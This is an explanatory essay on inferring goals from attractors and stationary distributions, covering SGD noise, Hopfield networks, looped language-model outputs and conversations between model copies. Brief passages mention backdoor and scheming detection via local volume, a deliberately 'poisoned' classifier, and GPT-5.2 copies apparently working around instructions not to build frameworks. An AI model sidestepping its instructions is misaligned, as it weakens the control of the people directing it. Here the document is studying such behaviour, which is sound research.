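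Near a minimum, the weights circulate only if the directions of strongest and weakest noise differ from the directions in which the loss curves most and least. Uneven noise alone is therefore not enough, and the weights don't circulate in either of the two bowls above. For example, let L = (x² + 3y²)/2 and let the noise variance be three times as large along the diagonal x = y as across it. The probability current then carries the weights clockwise round the minimum about once every 13 time units, even though the drift is directly down the gradient of L.

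In three small image classifiers, Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise pushed the weights in only 0.3–2% of the available directions, and that its strengths hardly changed between early and late training. To look for loops, they trained a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, regular components in the movement of its weights. This is indirect evidence of loops, because weights also move slowly and steadily while the loss is still gradually falling, and the gradient was still shrinking during the run. In their most striking example, the weights circle a saddle instead of settling in either of two minima. But the drift in that example is not the gradient of any loss, so gradient descent could not produce it.

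### The stationary distribution in recent work

Huang and Deng's review treats persistent currents as a normal feature of training. It reports that most rigorous results still depend on the small-learning-rate approximation, and that exact stationary distributions are known for one very simple kind of network, the diagonal linear network. With larger steps, even gradient descent without noise follows a slightly different function from L, approximately L + (η/4)|∇L|², where the added term penalizes steep places.

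Some networks have no spread-out stationary distribution from which to recover a utility function. If a network fits every example exactly, the slope of the loss on each example can be zero, in which case the noise vanishes and the weights stop moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows this for networks that only multiply and add. Without errors in the labels, the distribution collapses onto the same solution that noiseless gradient descent finds. An observer would learn which solution is best but nothing about the others, as when a subject always takes the better option. If random errors disturb the labels during training, the distribution resembles a Boltzmann distribution for a while, but it may eventually collapse too.

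The noise can also affect which of several solutions with equal loss training reaches. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model whose best solutions range from flat ones, where small changes to the weights hardly matter, to arbitrarily sharp ones. Training settles on a single degree of sharpness, which can be higher or lower than noiseless descent would reach, depending on how unevenly the label noise affects the network's outputs. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that, in a model with one flat and one sharp valley, gradient noise makes training spend a larger share of its time in the flat valley than the Boltzmann form predicts. A "preference" for flatness recovered from these shares would partly be a property of the noise.

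Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that a relation from the theory of ideal gases held to within about 3% for ResNet-18, an image classifier. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives the same relation from a symmetry of the training process, without assuming detailed balance or even a unique stationary distribution, so the fit is not evidence that the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution.

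Training usually stops long before the weights could explore all the attractors. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) work out the effect of this for a bowl-shaped loss when training has no noise. If L = (x² + 4y²)/2 and the starting weights are equally spread in both directions, their formula makes the spread in x about 20 times the spread in y after one time unit, compared with twice the spread in y under the Boltzmann form. For a network trained once from random weights, the number of starting points that lead to each solution is a more useful statistic.

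### How much of weight space leads to each solution

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured these basin shares directly (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020). In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They trained it about a million times from different random weights, each time until it made no training errors, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave all 100 images the same labels, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

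Mingard and colleagues then compared these shares with the probability of getting each function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit all 10,000 training images. Such networks are too rare to collect by sampling, so they calculated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that approximates very wide networks. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the probability for gradient descent and 99.96% for random sampling. Other common training methods, such as Adam, gave similar results.

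The reference measure here is m(f), the probability that random weights produce function f. If p(f) is the probability that training produces f, then ln(p/m) is roughly the same for all the common functions that fit the training data and very low for functions that don't. The recovered utility therefore has about two levels. Functions in the upper level differ greatly in basin share, mostly because the network's design makes simple functions much more abundant in weight space than complicated ones. An observer who took ln p as the utility would mistake this abundance for something that training selects.

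The comparison is limited to functions common enough to appear in a sample and to small networks. A hundred labels also describe only a small part of a network's behaviour, and agents that did equally well in training can later pursue different goals.

Scherlis and Belrose studied larger networks by a different method. They estimate a trained network's *local volume*, the probability that random starting weights would fall in the region around it where behaviour is nearly the same. They find the edge of this region by moving away from the trained weights in many random directions, stopping each time when the network's predictions have changed by 0.01 nats (a unit for the difference between probability distributions). For a region with n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge.

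With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the volume, so a random sample almost certainly misses the directions that contribute most. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using statistics that Adam collects during training, and correct for the uneven sampling. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. Their method is unlikely to overestimate the volume by much but may greatly underestimate it.

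Training can reach this region from starting weights far outside it, so the region is not a basin of attraction. Its size is closer to a measure of how complicated the network's behaviour is. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, also rewarding one of them for mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still did well on its ordinary training images, but it generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume than the other. It had the larger volume for much of the training, when the extra reward was mainly slowing its learning, and the ranking reversed after about 30,000 steps.

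They hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, scheming and other hidden behaviour. An unusually small volume could indicate that a network has learned something more complicated than its task requires, but it would not show what the network has learned.

### Hopfield's energy

We can now hold the weights fixed and let the activity move. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or damaged version of it. Each neuron i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and receives the input

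hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of neuron j's influence on neuron i. The neurons update one at a time. Each takes the sign of its input, or stays as it is if the input is zero. If no neuron influences itself and the weights are symmetric, so that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, the network has the energy

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

To see that E falls, suppose neuron k changes state. Every pair containing k appears twice in the sum, once with wₖⱼ and once with wⱼₖ. These weights are equal, so the terms containing sₖ add up to −sₖhₖ. Since sₖ and hₖ have opposite signs before the change and the same sign after it, this total goes from |hₖ| to −|hₖ|. Every change therefore lowers the energy by 2|hₖ|. The network has a finite number of patterns, so it must eventually stop changing.

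E is thus a Lyapunov function for the activity. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* points out that no individual neuron detects this energy, just as players in a potential game need not know its potential. The network is itself a potential game, in which neuron i has payoff sᵢhᵢ and −E is the shared potential.

The designer stores patterns by setting each weight wᵢⱼ to the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over the patterns, divided by the number of neurons, where ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern. If the patterns are few and different enough, each one is a minimum of the energy E. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes the network as retrieving the memory most closely associated with its initial state. But reversing every neuron's state doesn't change E, so the opposite of each stored pattern is also an attractor, with the same energy and an equally large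 basin. An observer who inferred the designer's aims from the attractors would include these opposites, which the designer didn't mean to store.

The proof also assumes that neurons update one at a time. If two neurons influence each other with weights of 1 and both update at once, a network that starts at (+1, −1) alternates between that state and (−1, +1) forever.

### Asymmetric weights

Now let neuron 2 influence neuron 1 with weight 1, and let neuron 1 influence neuron 2 with weight −1. Neuron 1 copies neuron 2, while neuron 2 takes the opposite state to neuron 1. The activity then runs through four states:

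(+1, +1) → (+1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, +1) → (+1, +1).

The cycle is the same whether the neurons update together or one at a time. No energy function can fall at every step of a cycle. Hopfield's formula gives every state an energy of zero because the two weights cancel. The neurons' updates follow the best responses in matching pennies, with neuron 1 as the player who wins when the coins match.

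Asymmetry doesn't always have this effect. For example, if the weights are 2 and 1, each neuron copies the other, and −s₁s₂ is an energy function. *A nonequilibrium-potential approach to competition in neural populations* (2018) derives a Lyapunov function for a broad class of networks without requiring symmetric weights, and finds no cycles in those networks.

Asymmetric weights can also be useful. *Critical Dynamics and Cyclic Memory Retrieval in Non-reciprocal Hopfield Networks* explains that adding a term linking each stored pattern to the next makes the network move through them in order. Hopfield had already noticed that asymmetric weights could cause such transitions. If the network spends equal time in each pattern, its stationary distribution doesn't reveal the order that the designer wanted the network to store.

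In *Nonequilibrium landscape theory of neural networks*, Yan, Zhao, Jin Wang and colleagues (2013) applied Wang's approach to asymmetric networks, because symmetric ones cannot oscillate. As with cell types, the landscape comes from −ln p, and the probability current accounts for the rest of the motion. If the two neurons above update with a little noise, the landscape is flat and the current accounts for all the regular motion. *Quantification of motor network dynamics in Parkinson's disease* applies the same method to a brain circuit.

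### A model that learned to circulate

In these examples someone chose the asymmetric weights. In *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling*, Baiesi and Rosso (2025) learned them by training a model that generates images. The model has 784 black or white pixels and five hidden neurons, and it alternates between producing an image from the hidden neurons and using that image to set their new states. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older model of this kind, the weights are the same in both directions, so the model has an energy function and the alternation satisfies detailed balance. Baiesi and Rosso allowed the weights in the two directions to differ.

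They trained 30 copies on 3,000 handwritten images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, changing only the random starting weights, and measured how far each was from detailed balance by its *entropy production*. This is the sum, over every pair of hidden states, of the difference between the flows in the two directions multiplied by the logarithm of their ratio. It is zero under detailed balance and about 1.76 per step for the circular chooser who moves forward nine times in ten.

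All 30 models violated detailed balance. This is unsurprising, because detailed balance requires a precise match between the two sets of weights, and nothing in training favored such a match. The more informative results are that none of the models came close to detailed balance, and that only models with high entropy production generated the three digits in nearly equal proportions, as in the data. One of these cycled regularly from 1 to 2 to 0 and back to 1. A restricted Boltzmann machine of the same size fitted the data less well and tended to produce the same digit many times in a row. Among the 30 models, however, the likelihood of the data, which training maximized, showed no systematic relation to entropy production.

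The training images had no order, so nothing in the objective favoured going from 1 to 2 over going from 2 to 1. The cycle helped the model visit all three digits, but its direction was incidental. The network that stores a sequence, by contrast, is meant to go through its patterns in a particular direction. The probability current looks much the same in both networks, so an observer would have to know how each was made to tell them apart.

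Someone can know a network's loss and energy landscapes completely and still not know what the network is for. Suppose a trained network at a front door settles into a pattern of activity when it is given an image of the owner's face, and this pattern opens the lock. The loss helps to explain why training produced these weights, and an energy function, if the network has one, shows which faces lead to the pattern. If an electrician then swaps two wires in the lock, the same pattern will lock the owner out, although neither function has changed.

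## Language models run in loops

A network with fixed weights can also form a dynamical system through its output. If someone repeatedly feeds a language model's answer back to it as the next prompt, the texts form a chain, and an observer can look for attractors in it. In the experiments with colours and gambles, a program proposed each new option, and the model only chose between it and the current one. In a loop, the model proposes the next state itself. Because nobody controls these proposals, there is no known baseline to divide the frequencies by.

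Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models move between states in such loops in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*. They reported a tendency towards detailed balance, and suggested that models generate text by implicitly learning a potential function rather than rules and strategies. If they are right, an observer could recover that function from the moves and use it to describe what the model tends towards in a given task.

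### Words that add up to 100

If we number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, WIZARDS and BUZZY both add up to 100. Song and colleagues gave a model one such word, asked for another, and used valid answers as new prompts. They collected 20,000 answers from each of three models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano gave 645 different valid words, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 13, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave five. The table shows all of Claude's answers.

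| Word given | Valid answers | No valid new word |
|---|---|---|
| BUZZY | ATTITUDE 2,055, TURKEY 1,254 | 218 |
| TURKEY | ATTITUDE 3,521 | 74 |
| PERSONAL | ATTITUDE 3,500 | 0 |
| PROBLEM | ATTITUDE 3,401 | 0 |
| DISCIPLINE | ATTITUDE 2,435 | 0 |
| ATTITUDE | PERSONAL 31, PROBLEM 27, DISCIPLINE 4 | 3,480 |

From ATTITUDE, 98% of Claude's attempts failed, because the answer either had a different letter sum or was ATTITUDE again. A chain that stays at its current word after a failure spends about 98% of its time at ATTITUDE. The starting word hardly matters. Song and colleagues also ran ten-step chains from 100 varied starts, including nonsense such as ZZXX. ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's, and Gemini then alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. Motivational speakers often point out that the letters of ATTITUDE add up to 100, so the word may simply have appeared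 next to this sum many times in the models' training data.

To get a potential from the moves, let T(f→g) be the probability that a model answers g when given f. Song and colleagues look for the function V that minimizes

S = Σ T(f→g)·exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of states. Frequent uphill moves make S large. (They call S an action, but it is not the path cost from the plankton example.) If x = V(f) − V(g), a single pair contributes T(f→g)e^(−x/2) + T(g→f)e^(x/2), which is smallest when

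x = ln[T(f→g)/T(g→f)].

Under detailed balance, there is a function V whose difference between any two states equals the log ratio of the transition probabilities in the two directions. Otherwise, no V fits every pair exactly, and the fitted V is a compromise between them. In Claude's case, the move from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE always happened and the reverse happened 31 times in 3,542, so V is ln(3,542/31), or about 4.7, higher at PERSONAL than at ATTITUDE.

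For GPT-5 Nano, Song and colleagues also calculated the stationary distribution from the measured moves. It was unique because, within a group of 630 of the 645 words, the model could get from any word to any other. The distribution's negative logarithm had a correlation of 0.97 with V after they averaged similar values, but the fitted line had a slope of 1.30, where exact detailed balance would give 1. The two methods therefore largely agree on the ranking but less well on the size of the differences.

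### Testing for detailed balance

Claude's answers can't show whether detailed balance holds. Once the chain has left BUZZY and TURKEY, it never returns to them, and the remaining moves all run between ATTITUDE and one of three other words. These moves form a tree, and a chain on a tree always satisfies detailed balance.

GPT-5 Nano's moves form loops. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words with observed moves between every pair, and applied what amounts to Kolmogorov's cycle test. Within sampling error, going round a triplet was as likely in one direction as in the other.

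The second task used an agent, a program that calls language models repeatedly and stores the results, to search for formulas that fit measurements of flow in rough pipes. Each prompt described the data and showed one earlier formula, drawn almost at random from those already found, and a model replied with new formulas. Each state was a formula, such as a·tanh(bx) + c. The agent used several models and prompts and made 50,228 moves between 7,484 formulas. The 620 triplets in these data also agreed with detailed balance within the measurement error.

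As an overall measure, Song and colleagues correlated the logarithm of T(f→g)/T(g→f) with the difference in fitted potential. A fit can produce some correlation by itself, so they calculated two comparison values for each task. The lower value comes from data in which they replaced each state's answers with random states. The upper value comes from simulated data that obey detailed balance and have the same number of samples.

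| Task and model | Pairs tested | Random answers | Measured | Detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words with a sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
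| Meaningless strings of numbers, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

In the last task, the model predicted the next number in a random string, and a program used the prediction as the seed for a new string. This chain clearly violated detailed balance, so a loop with a language model in it can fail the test. In the other tasks, the measured value is closer to the upper comparison than to the lower one, although two of these results are based on very few pairs and the value for the five-letter words is only a little past halfway.

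The test covers only a small part of each chain. No reverse was observed for 8,805 of the 9,473 different moves that GPT-5 Nano made, or for 18,935 of the 21,697 different moves between formulas. Some of the missing reverse moves are probably just rare. GPT-5 Nano made about 32 attempts per word on average, so a move with a probability of 2% would go unseen about half the time. Others may never happen. A model that went from A to B to C and back to A, and never the other way, would violate detailed balance as badly as possible, but the test would exclude this loop because its triplets require moves in both directions.

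Song and colleagues examined the one-way pairs, where moves between two states were seen in only one direction. If a model never produced g in N attempts from f, the probability of that move is unlikely to be much more than 1/N, which sets a minimum for the difference in potential between the two states. Most pairs met this minimum. But the fit itself increases the difference in potential for one-way pairs, so a pair could meet the minimum even if the reverse move were impossible.

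### A generator that ignores its input

Even a perfect result wouldn't establish that a model had learned a potential in any interesting sense. By a one-line calculation of our own, a generator that ignores its input always satisfies detailed balance. Suppose it answers g with probability q(g), whatever it was given. Then

q(f)·T(f→g) = q(f)·q(g) = q(g)·T(g→f),

so q is the stationary distribution and V = −ln q. A machine that drew words from a hat would pass, and its potential would record how many slips of paper carried each word.

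Real models don't ignore the prompt completely. Claude answered TURKEY more than a third of the time after BUZZY and never after any other word. But some kinds of dependence on the prompt leave the result intact. Suppose a model weighs each answer by its familiarity q(g) and by its similarity to the current word, s(f,g), which is the same in both directions. Then T(f→g) = q(g)s(f,g)/Z(f), where Z(f) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and

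q(f)Z(f)·T(f→g) = q(f)·q(g)·s(f,g).

Swapping f and g leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so detailed balance holds again. A rule against repeating the current word only sets s(f,f) to zero. A model that produces familiar words somewhat like the last one would therefore pass the test without having any goal.

The comparison with random answers doesn't rule this out, because it makes every answer equally popular. A better comparison would keep each answer's overall popularity and shuffle only which prompts it followed. If the correlation remained after the shuffle, popularity would be enough to explain it.

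Song and colleagues suggest that the potential may reflect the model's estimate of how far a state is from the goal. In the word puzzle, however, every state already meets the goal, because the letters of every valid word add up to 100. The difference of 4.7 in potential between PERSONAL and ATTITUDE must come from something else, most likely how readily the model produces each word.

The formulas give a better test, since some fit the data more closely than others. Among the examples that Song and colleagues list, a·tanh(bx + c) + d has a potential of 5.70, while the simpler a·tanh(bx) + c has −1.57. Under detailed balance, a model should therefore be about 1,400 times as likely to move from the first to the second as to move back. But the second formula can't fit the data better, because it is the first with the constant inside the tanh set to zero. Song and colleagues stress that models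 tend to choose low-potential formulas even when they don't perform better on the data.

They also used an AI search to find an explicit rule for V based on features such as a formula's complexity and whether its syntax is valid. The best rule had 49 adjustable parameters. Of the 9,769 moves with a probability above 5%, 69.56% went downhill under this rule, 25.83% went uphill and the rest were level. This is better than the even split we would expect from a rule unrelated to the moves, but the search fitted the rule to these same moves. The result suggests that the models favor certain kinds of formula, which is useful to know when an agent is meant to find the most accurate one.

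The loop's design also affects the size of the potential differences. Suppose the agent samples several candidates at each step and moves only if at least n of them are the same, where n is more than half. Song and colleagues show that when the individual probabilities are small, this voting rule multiplies V by about n. An observer who saw only the resulting chain couldn't separate the model's tendencies from the voting rule, just as an observer of a choice chain can't separate a subject's utilities from how decisive the subject is.

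### Paraphrases that alternate

Models can also alternate when they rewrite longer texts, as Gemini did between two words. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier. The researchers had expected the models to keep producing new wordings, since most sentences can be phrased in many ways. In one example, the word "safeguard" in a sentence about the US Senate filibuster became "protection" and then "safeguard" again.

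To measure this, Wang and colleagues used an edit distance, the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. They averaged the distance between each version and the one two steps before it, then subtracted the average from 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Meta's Llama3-70B scored 0.60, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycles are only approximate, with the texts alternating between two clusters of similar wordings.

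A two-step cycle does not rule out a potential. As with two gene variants, moves between two texts A and B always balance, so a chain that alternates between them satisfies detailed balance, with V(A) = V(B).

Wang and colleagues measured how predictable each paraphrase was from the version before it, and how predictable the earlier version was from the later one. At first, the earlier version was much harder to predict. Over the rounds, the two became about equally predictable, as expected when a chain alternates between two equally common texts.

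The instruction to paraphrase probably explains why the chain alternates instead of stopping. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the model can't stay at its favourite wording and moves to the next best one. The favourite is a valid paraphrase of this second wording, so the model then returns to it. Gemini had to find a new word each time, which would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues similarly trace the cycles to tasks that a model can undo. They found cycles when models repeatedly polished a text (0.86), clarified it (0.83) or translated it back and forth (0.87).

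The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated between four models, so the preferred wordings aren't specific to one model or prompt. But at each step the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which makes a chain settle more easily. Like the choices of a subject who always takes the better option, such a chain reveals little beyond the top of the ranking.

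### Two copies in conversation

Two copies of a model can also talk to each other. Each message then depends on the whole conversation so far, so the state is the transcript. A transcript only gets longer, so no state ever recurs and the test for detailed balance no longer applies. Topics and styles can still recur. When researchers call these attractors, they mean that conversations come to share certain features and then keep them.

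The best-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90–100% of their interactions, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. In most conversations, they then thanked each other elaborately before turning to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emoji and blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalled sorting through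 the transcripts and finding that all of them followed nearly the same course.

Conversations between language models end up in different places depending on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied seven models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. When each model debated a copy of itself, the models' average paths began close together and then separated. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself much more than the others, and xAI's Grok 4.1 was the most combative.

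Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The average squared distance between two clouds of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never be below 1, and the scores above 1 that they point out for every model don't show separation. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence, because conversations with different random seeds ended in similar regions. The models also separated when neither copy had a side to defend.

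When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself. Claude Haiku moved only 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 Nano moved 67% of the way. The models also moved sideways from the line between the two usual endpoints, typically by about 80% of its length. Some of this sideways movement is probably random variation between conversations, but it means where a pair ends up isn't simply a compromise between two fixed targets.

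In informal experiments that circulated on AI safety forums in February 2026, each of the leading models ended its conversations in roughly the same way across five differently worded open prompts. GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures, and Grok drifted into a mixture of technical and spiritual language. In the same experiments, the endings for OLMo, an open model, changed from one training stage to the next. After one stage, every conversation ended with two messages alternating word for word. The finished model had no single characteristic ending.

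The way Claude's conversations end has also changed. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations, with 200 conversations for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, 32% ended in the bliss state, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 instead tended to finish by exchanging single emoji (57%), and Mythos Preview most often got stuck in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end (55%).

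*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), a later study, reports a different result for the 4.5 generation. In conversations of 60 messages between copies of the same model, four of the seven models tested reached the bliss state and stayed there. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one model each from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the state is not unique to Anthropic's models. The two studies used different prompts and different definitions. Anthropic looked for strings of celebratory affirmations and symbols, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort the messages into six phases and counted the last two. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 has this attractor therefore depends partly on how the conversation starts and what is counted.

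### A preference, an amplified bias or the setup

Some evidence fits the idea that Claude Opus 4 preferred the bliss state. In automated safety tests, where the model had specific and sometimes harmful tasks, it still reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. When Anthropic showed it the transcripts, it described the exchanges as positive and concluded that they should continue. But when the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the bliss state. They may still have wanted to reach it and ended the conversation out of polite habit. However, if the recovered utility function ranked the bliss state highest, we would expect them to have carried on.

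Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), proposed that repetition amplifies a small bias. He compared this to an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture exactly, then to reproduce the copy, and so on. After many rounds, the people in the picture had turned into grotesque caricatures of black people, whoever they were at the start. He suggested that the model had a slight tendency to make images more diverse, too small to notice in a single copy. Claude may similarly have a slight tendency towards spiritual topics, perhaps because its training for friendliness and open-mindedness produced a character that Alexander calls "kind of a hippie". Claude would still give an ordinary answer to a question about flatworm genetics, which keeps it on the subject.

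A constant bias would act too slowly to explain the transcripts. If each message made the conversation 0.1 percentage points more spiritual, 60 messages would bring it to only about 6%. But if a conversation starts at 0.1% and each message raises the level by a fifth, it passes 50% after 35 messages. The explanation therefore works only if each copy responds to the other's tone and slightly exceeds it. Even then, it explains the later stages better than the first, because Claude Opus 4 turned to consciousness almost immediately, before repetition could have amplified much. Researchers could measure the drift directly, instead of inferring it from the endpoints, by starting conversations at different levels of spiritual content and checking whether the next message has more or less of it.

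An amplified bias and a preference can also produce the same long-run frequencies. Suppose a conversation has 51 levels, from mundane to blissful, and each message moves it up one level with probability 0.52 or down one with probability 0.48. In the long run, the top level is about 55 times as common as the bottom one, because (0.52/0.48)^50 is about 55. If utility is the logarithm of frequency, the top level is therefore about 4 units above the bottom, although each step adds only about 0.08. Under this definition, the bias is the utility function. But if someone puts an obstacle in the way, like the barrier in front of the ball and the robot, a system with a goal should find a way round it, while a drifting one should end up somewhere else.

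The forum experiments included a rough version of this test. The experimenters told GPT-5.2 not to design systems or frameworks, and not to use numbered versions or decision trees. Conversations between copies of the model began normally, but by the 22nd turn the copies were building a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. This looks like working around the instructions, but it would also happen if a bias towards structure affected every sentence and the instructions blocked only its most obvious forms. When the experimenters also gave the copies rock climbing as a topic, the copies stayed on it, though their discussion became very technical.

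In work by Tacheny that Ko and Geiping cite, the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether a loop settled down or kept exploring. The conversation can also change the answers researchers might use to check for a preference. Before and after the conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire about the world. Afterwards, the models rated the world as better, safer and more alive, and they agreed less often that everything has a mechanical explanation. The opening prompt alone produced part of this change. Utilities fitted to a model's stated choices might therefore depend on whether researchers collect those choices before or after the loop.

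Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that models responded more safely to harmful requests after the conversations, especially after those that ended in bliss. The researchers were cautious about attributing the larger effect to the bliss state, because the conversations that reached it came largely from different models than those that didn't. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed.

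Anthropic considers it unclear whether the differences between its models are personalities in a meaningful sense or stylistic habits from training. It also observed that the conversations lacked direction without an outside goal. Copies sometimes invented a small project but dropped it within a few turns. For Mythos Preview, the most frequent ending is a poor guide to any preference, because many of the messages in that ending are attempts to leave. In one conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and kept exchanging farewells and emoji. Each promised that the next message would be the last, but the program prompted another reply every time.

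## The free energy principle: treating a steady state as a preference

The farewells of Mythos Preview show that a system's most frequent state may have little to do with what it prefers. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), the neuroscientist Karl Friston and Ping Ao take nearly the opposite view of living things. They argue that an organism values the states it frequents, and that the value of a state is the logarithm of its long-run density. Ao's way of splitting the drift also gave one of the four definitions of a cell type's height.

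Their argument starts from what it takes to remain a particular kind of thing. A fish stays alive by keeping its temperature, chemistry and surroundings within certain limits. Random disturbances would eventually push it outside these limits, so its behaviour must keep bringing it back. If it succeeds for long enough, its states have a stationary density p. The *surprisal* of a state x is −ln p(x), which is low for common states, such as being in water, and high for rare ones, such as lying on a riverbank. Value is negative surprisal, U(x) = ln p(x).

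So far this is only a definition. The claim about behaviour is that the drift has the form

f = (Γ + Q)∇U,

where Γ is half the variance of the noise. This is Ao's formula for the height of a cell type with the sign reversed, so Q again supplies the circulation, and U never falls along the noiseless motion. A fish that keeps returning to its usual states moves as if it were seeking value.

Friston and Ao include circulation in this account from the start. They stress that value alone doesn't determine behaviour, because many choices of Q go with the same U. Their example is a car that must park halfway up a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to back away from the target first to gain speed. They gave a simulated driver expectations about how the car would move, with strong friction at the target and negative friction elsewhere. The driver acted to make these expectations come true and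 soon parked the car, without having learned a value for each state.

However, the formula for the drift doesn't cover every steady state. In one of the two-variable examples that accompanied the plankton model, the density peaks at (0, 0) but the attractor is at (0.5, 0). U is flat at the peak, so the formula gives a drift of zero there, but the actual drift is 0.5 in the x direction. A circulation like this one requires a Q that varies from state to state, which adds another term to the drift. Later versions of the theory avoid the problem by assuming that Γ and Q are constant or nearly constant.

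### From a boundary to a belief

A fish can't calculate its surprisal, because that would require knowing how often every state of its surroundings occurs. Friston's wider theory, the *free energy principle*, describes how an organism could lower its surprisal anyway. The theory sorts states into four groups. Internal states belong to the organism and external ones to its surroundings. Sensory states carry influence inwards, and active states carry it outwards. The sensory and active states form a *Markov blanket* if, once they are known, the internal states provide no further information about the external ones. For a single cell, the blanket might be the membrane.

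The internal states then stand for a belief q about what is outside. If b is the state of the blanket, the *free energy* is

F = −ln p(b) + D(q ‖ p(external | b)),

where D measures how far the belief is from the true probabilities of the external states given b. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

Suppose a fish's skin feels wet 98% of the time and dry 2%. When it feels dry, the fish is out of the water in 60% of cases, and in the rest the receptors have misfired. Feeling dry has a surprisal of 3.91. If the fish's internal state encodes only a 1% chance of being out of the water, D is 0.86 and the free energy is 4.77. Correcting the belief to 60% lowers the free energy to 3.91. To lower it further, the fish has to act. If it flops back into the water, feels wet, and has an accurate belief again, its free energy is 0.02.

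According to Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, we can interpret any system with a steady state and a Markov blanket as approximating inference. Each state of the blanket has an average internal state and a distribution of external states, so we can treat the average as a belief in that distribution. Apart from circulation, the drift climbs the log density, so the average internal state moves as if it were updating the belief, and the active states move as if to keep the system where it usually is. They call this "self-evidencing". They add that the interpretation holds only for averages, like those neuroscientists take over many responses to the same stimulus. They do not claim that such systems minimize free energy, only that we can always read them this way.

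### Two kinds of boundary

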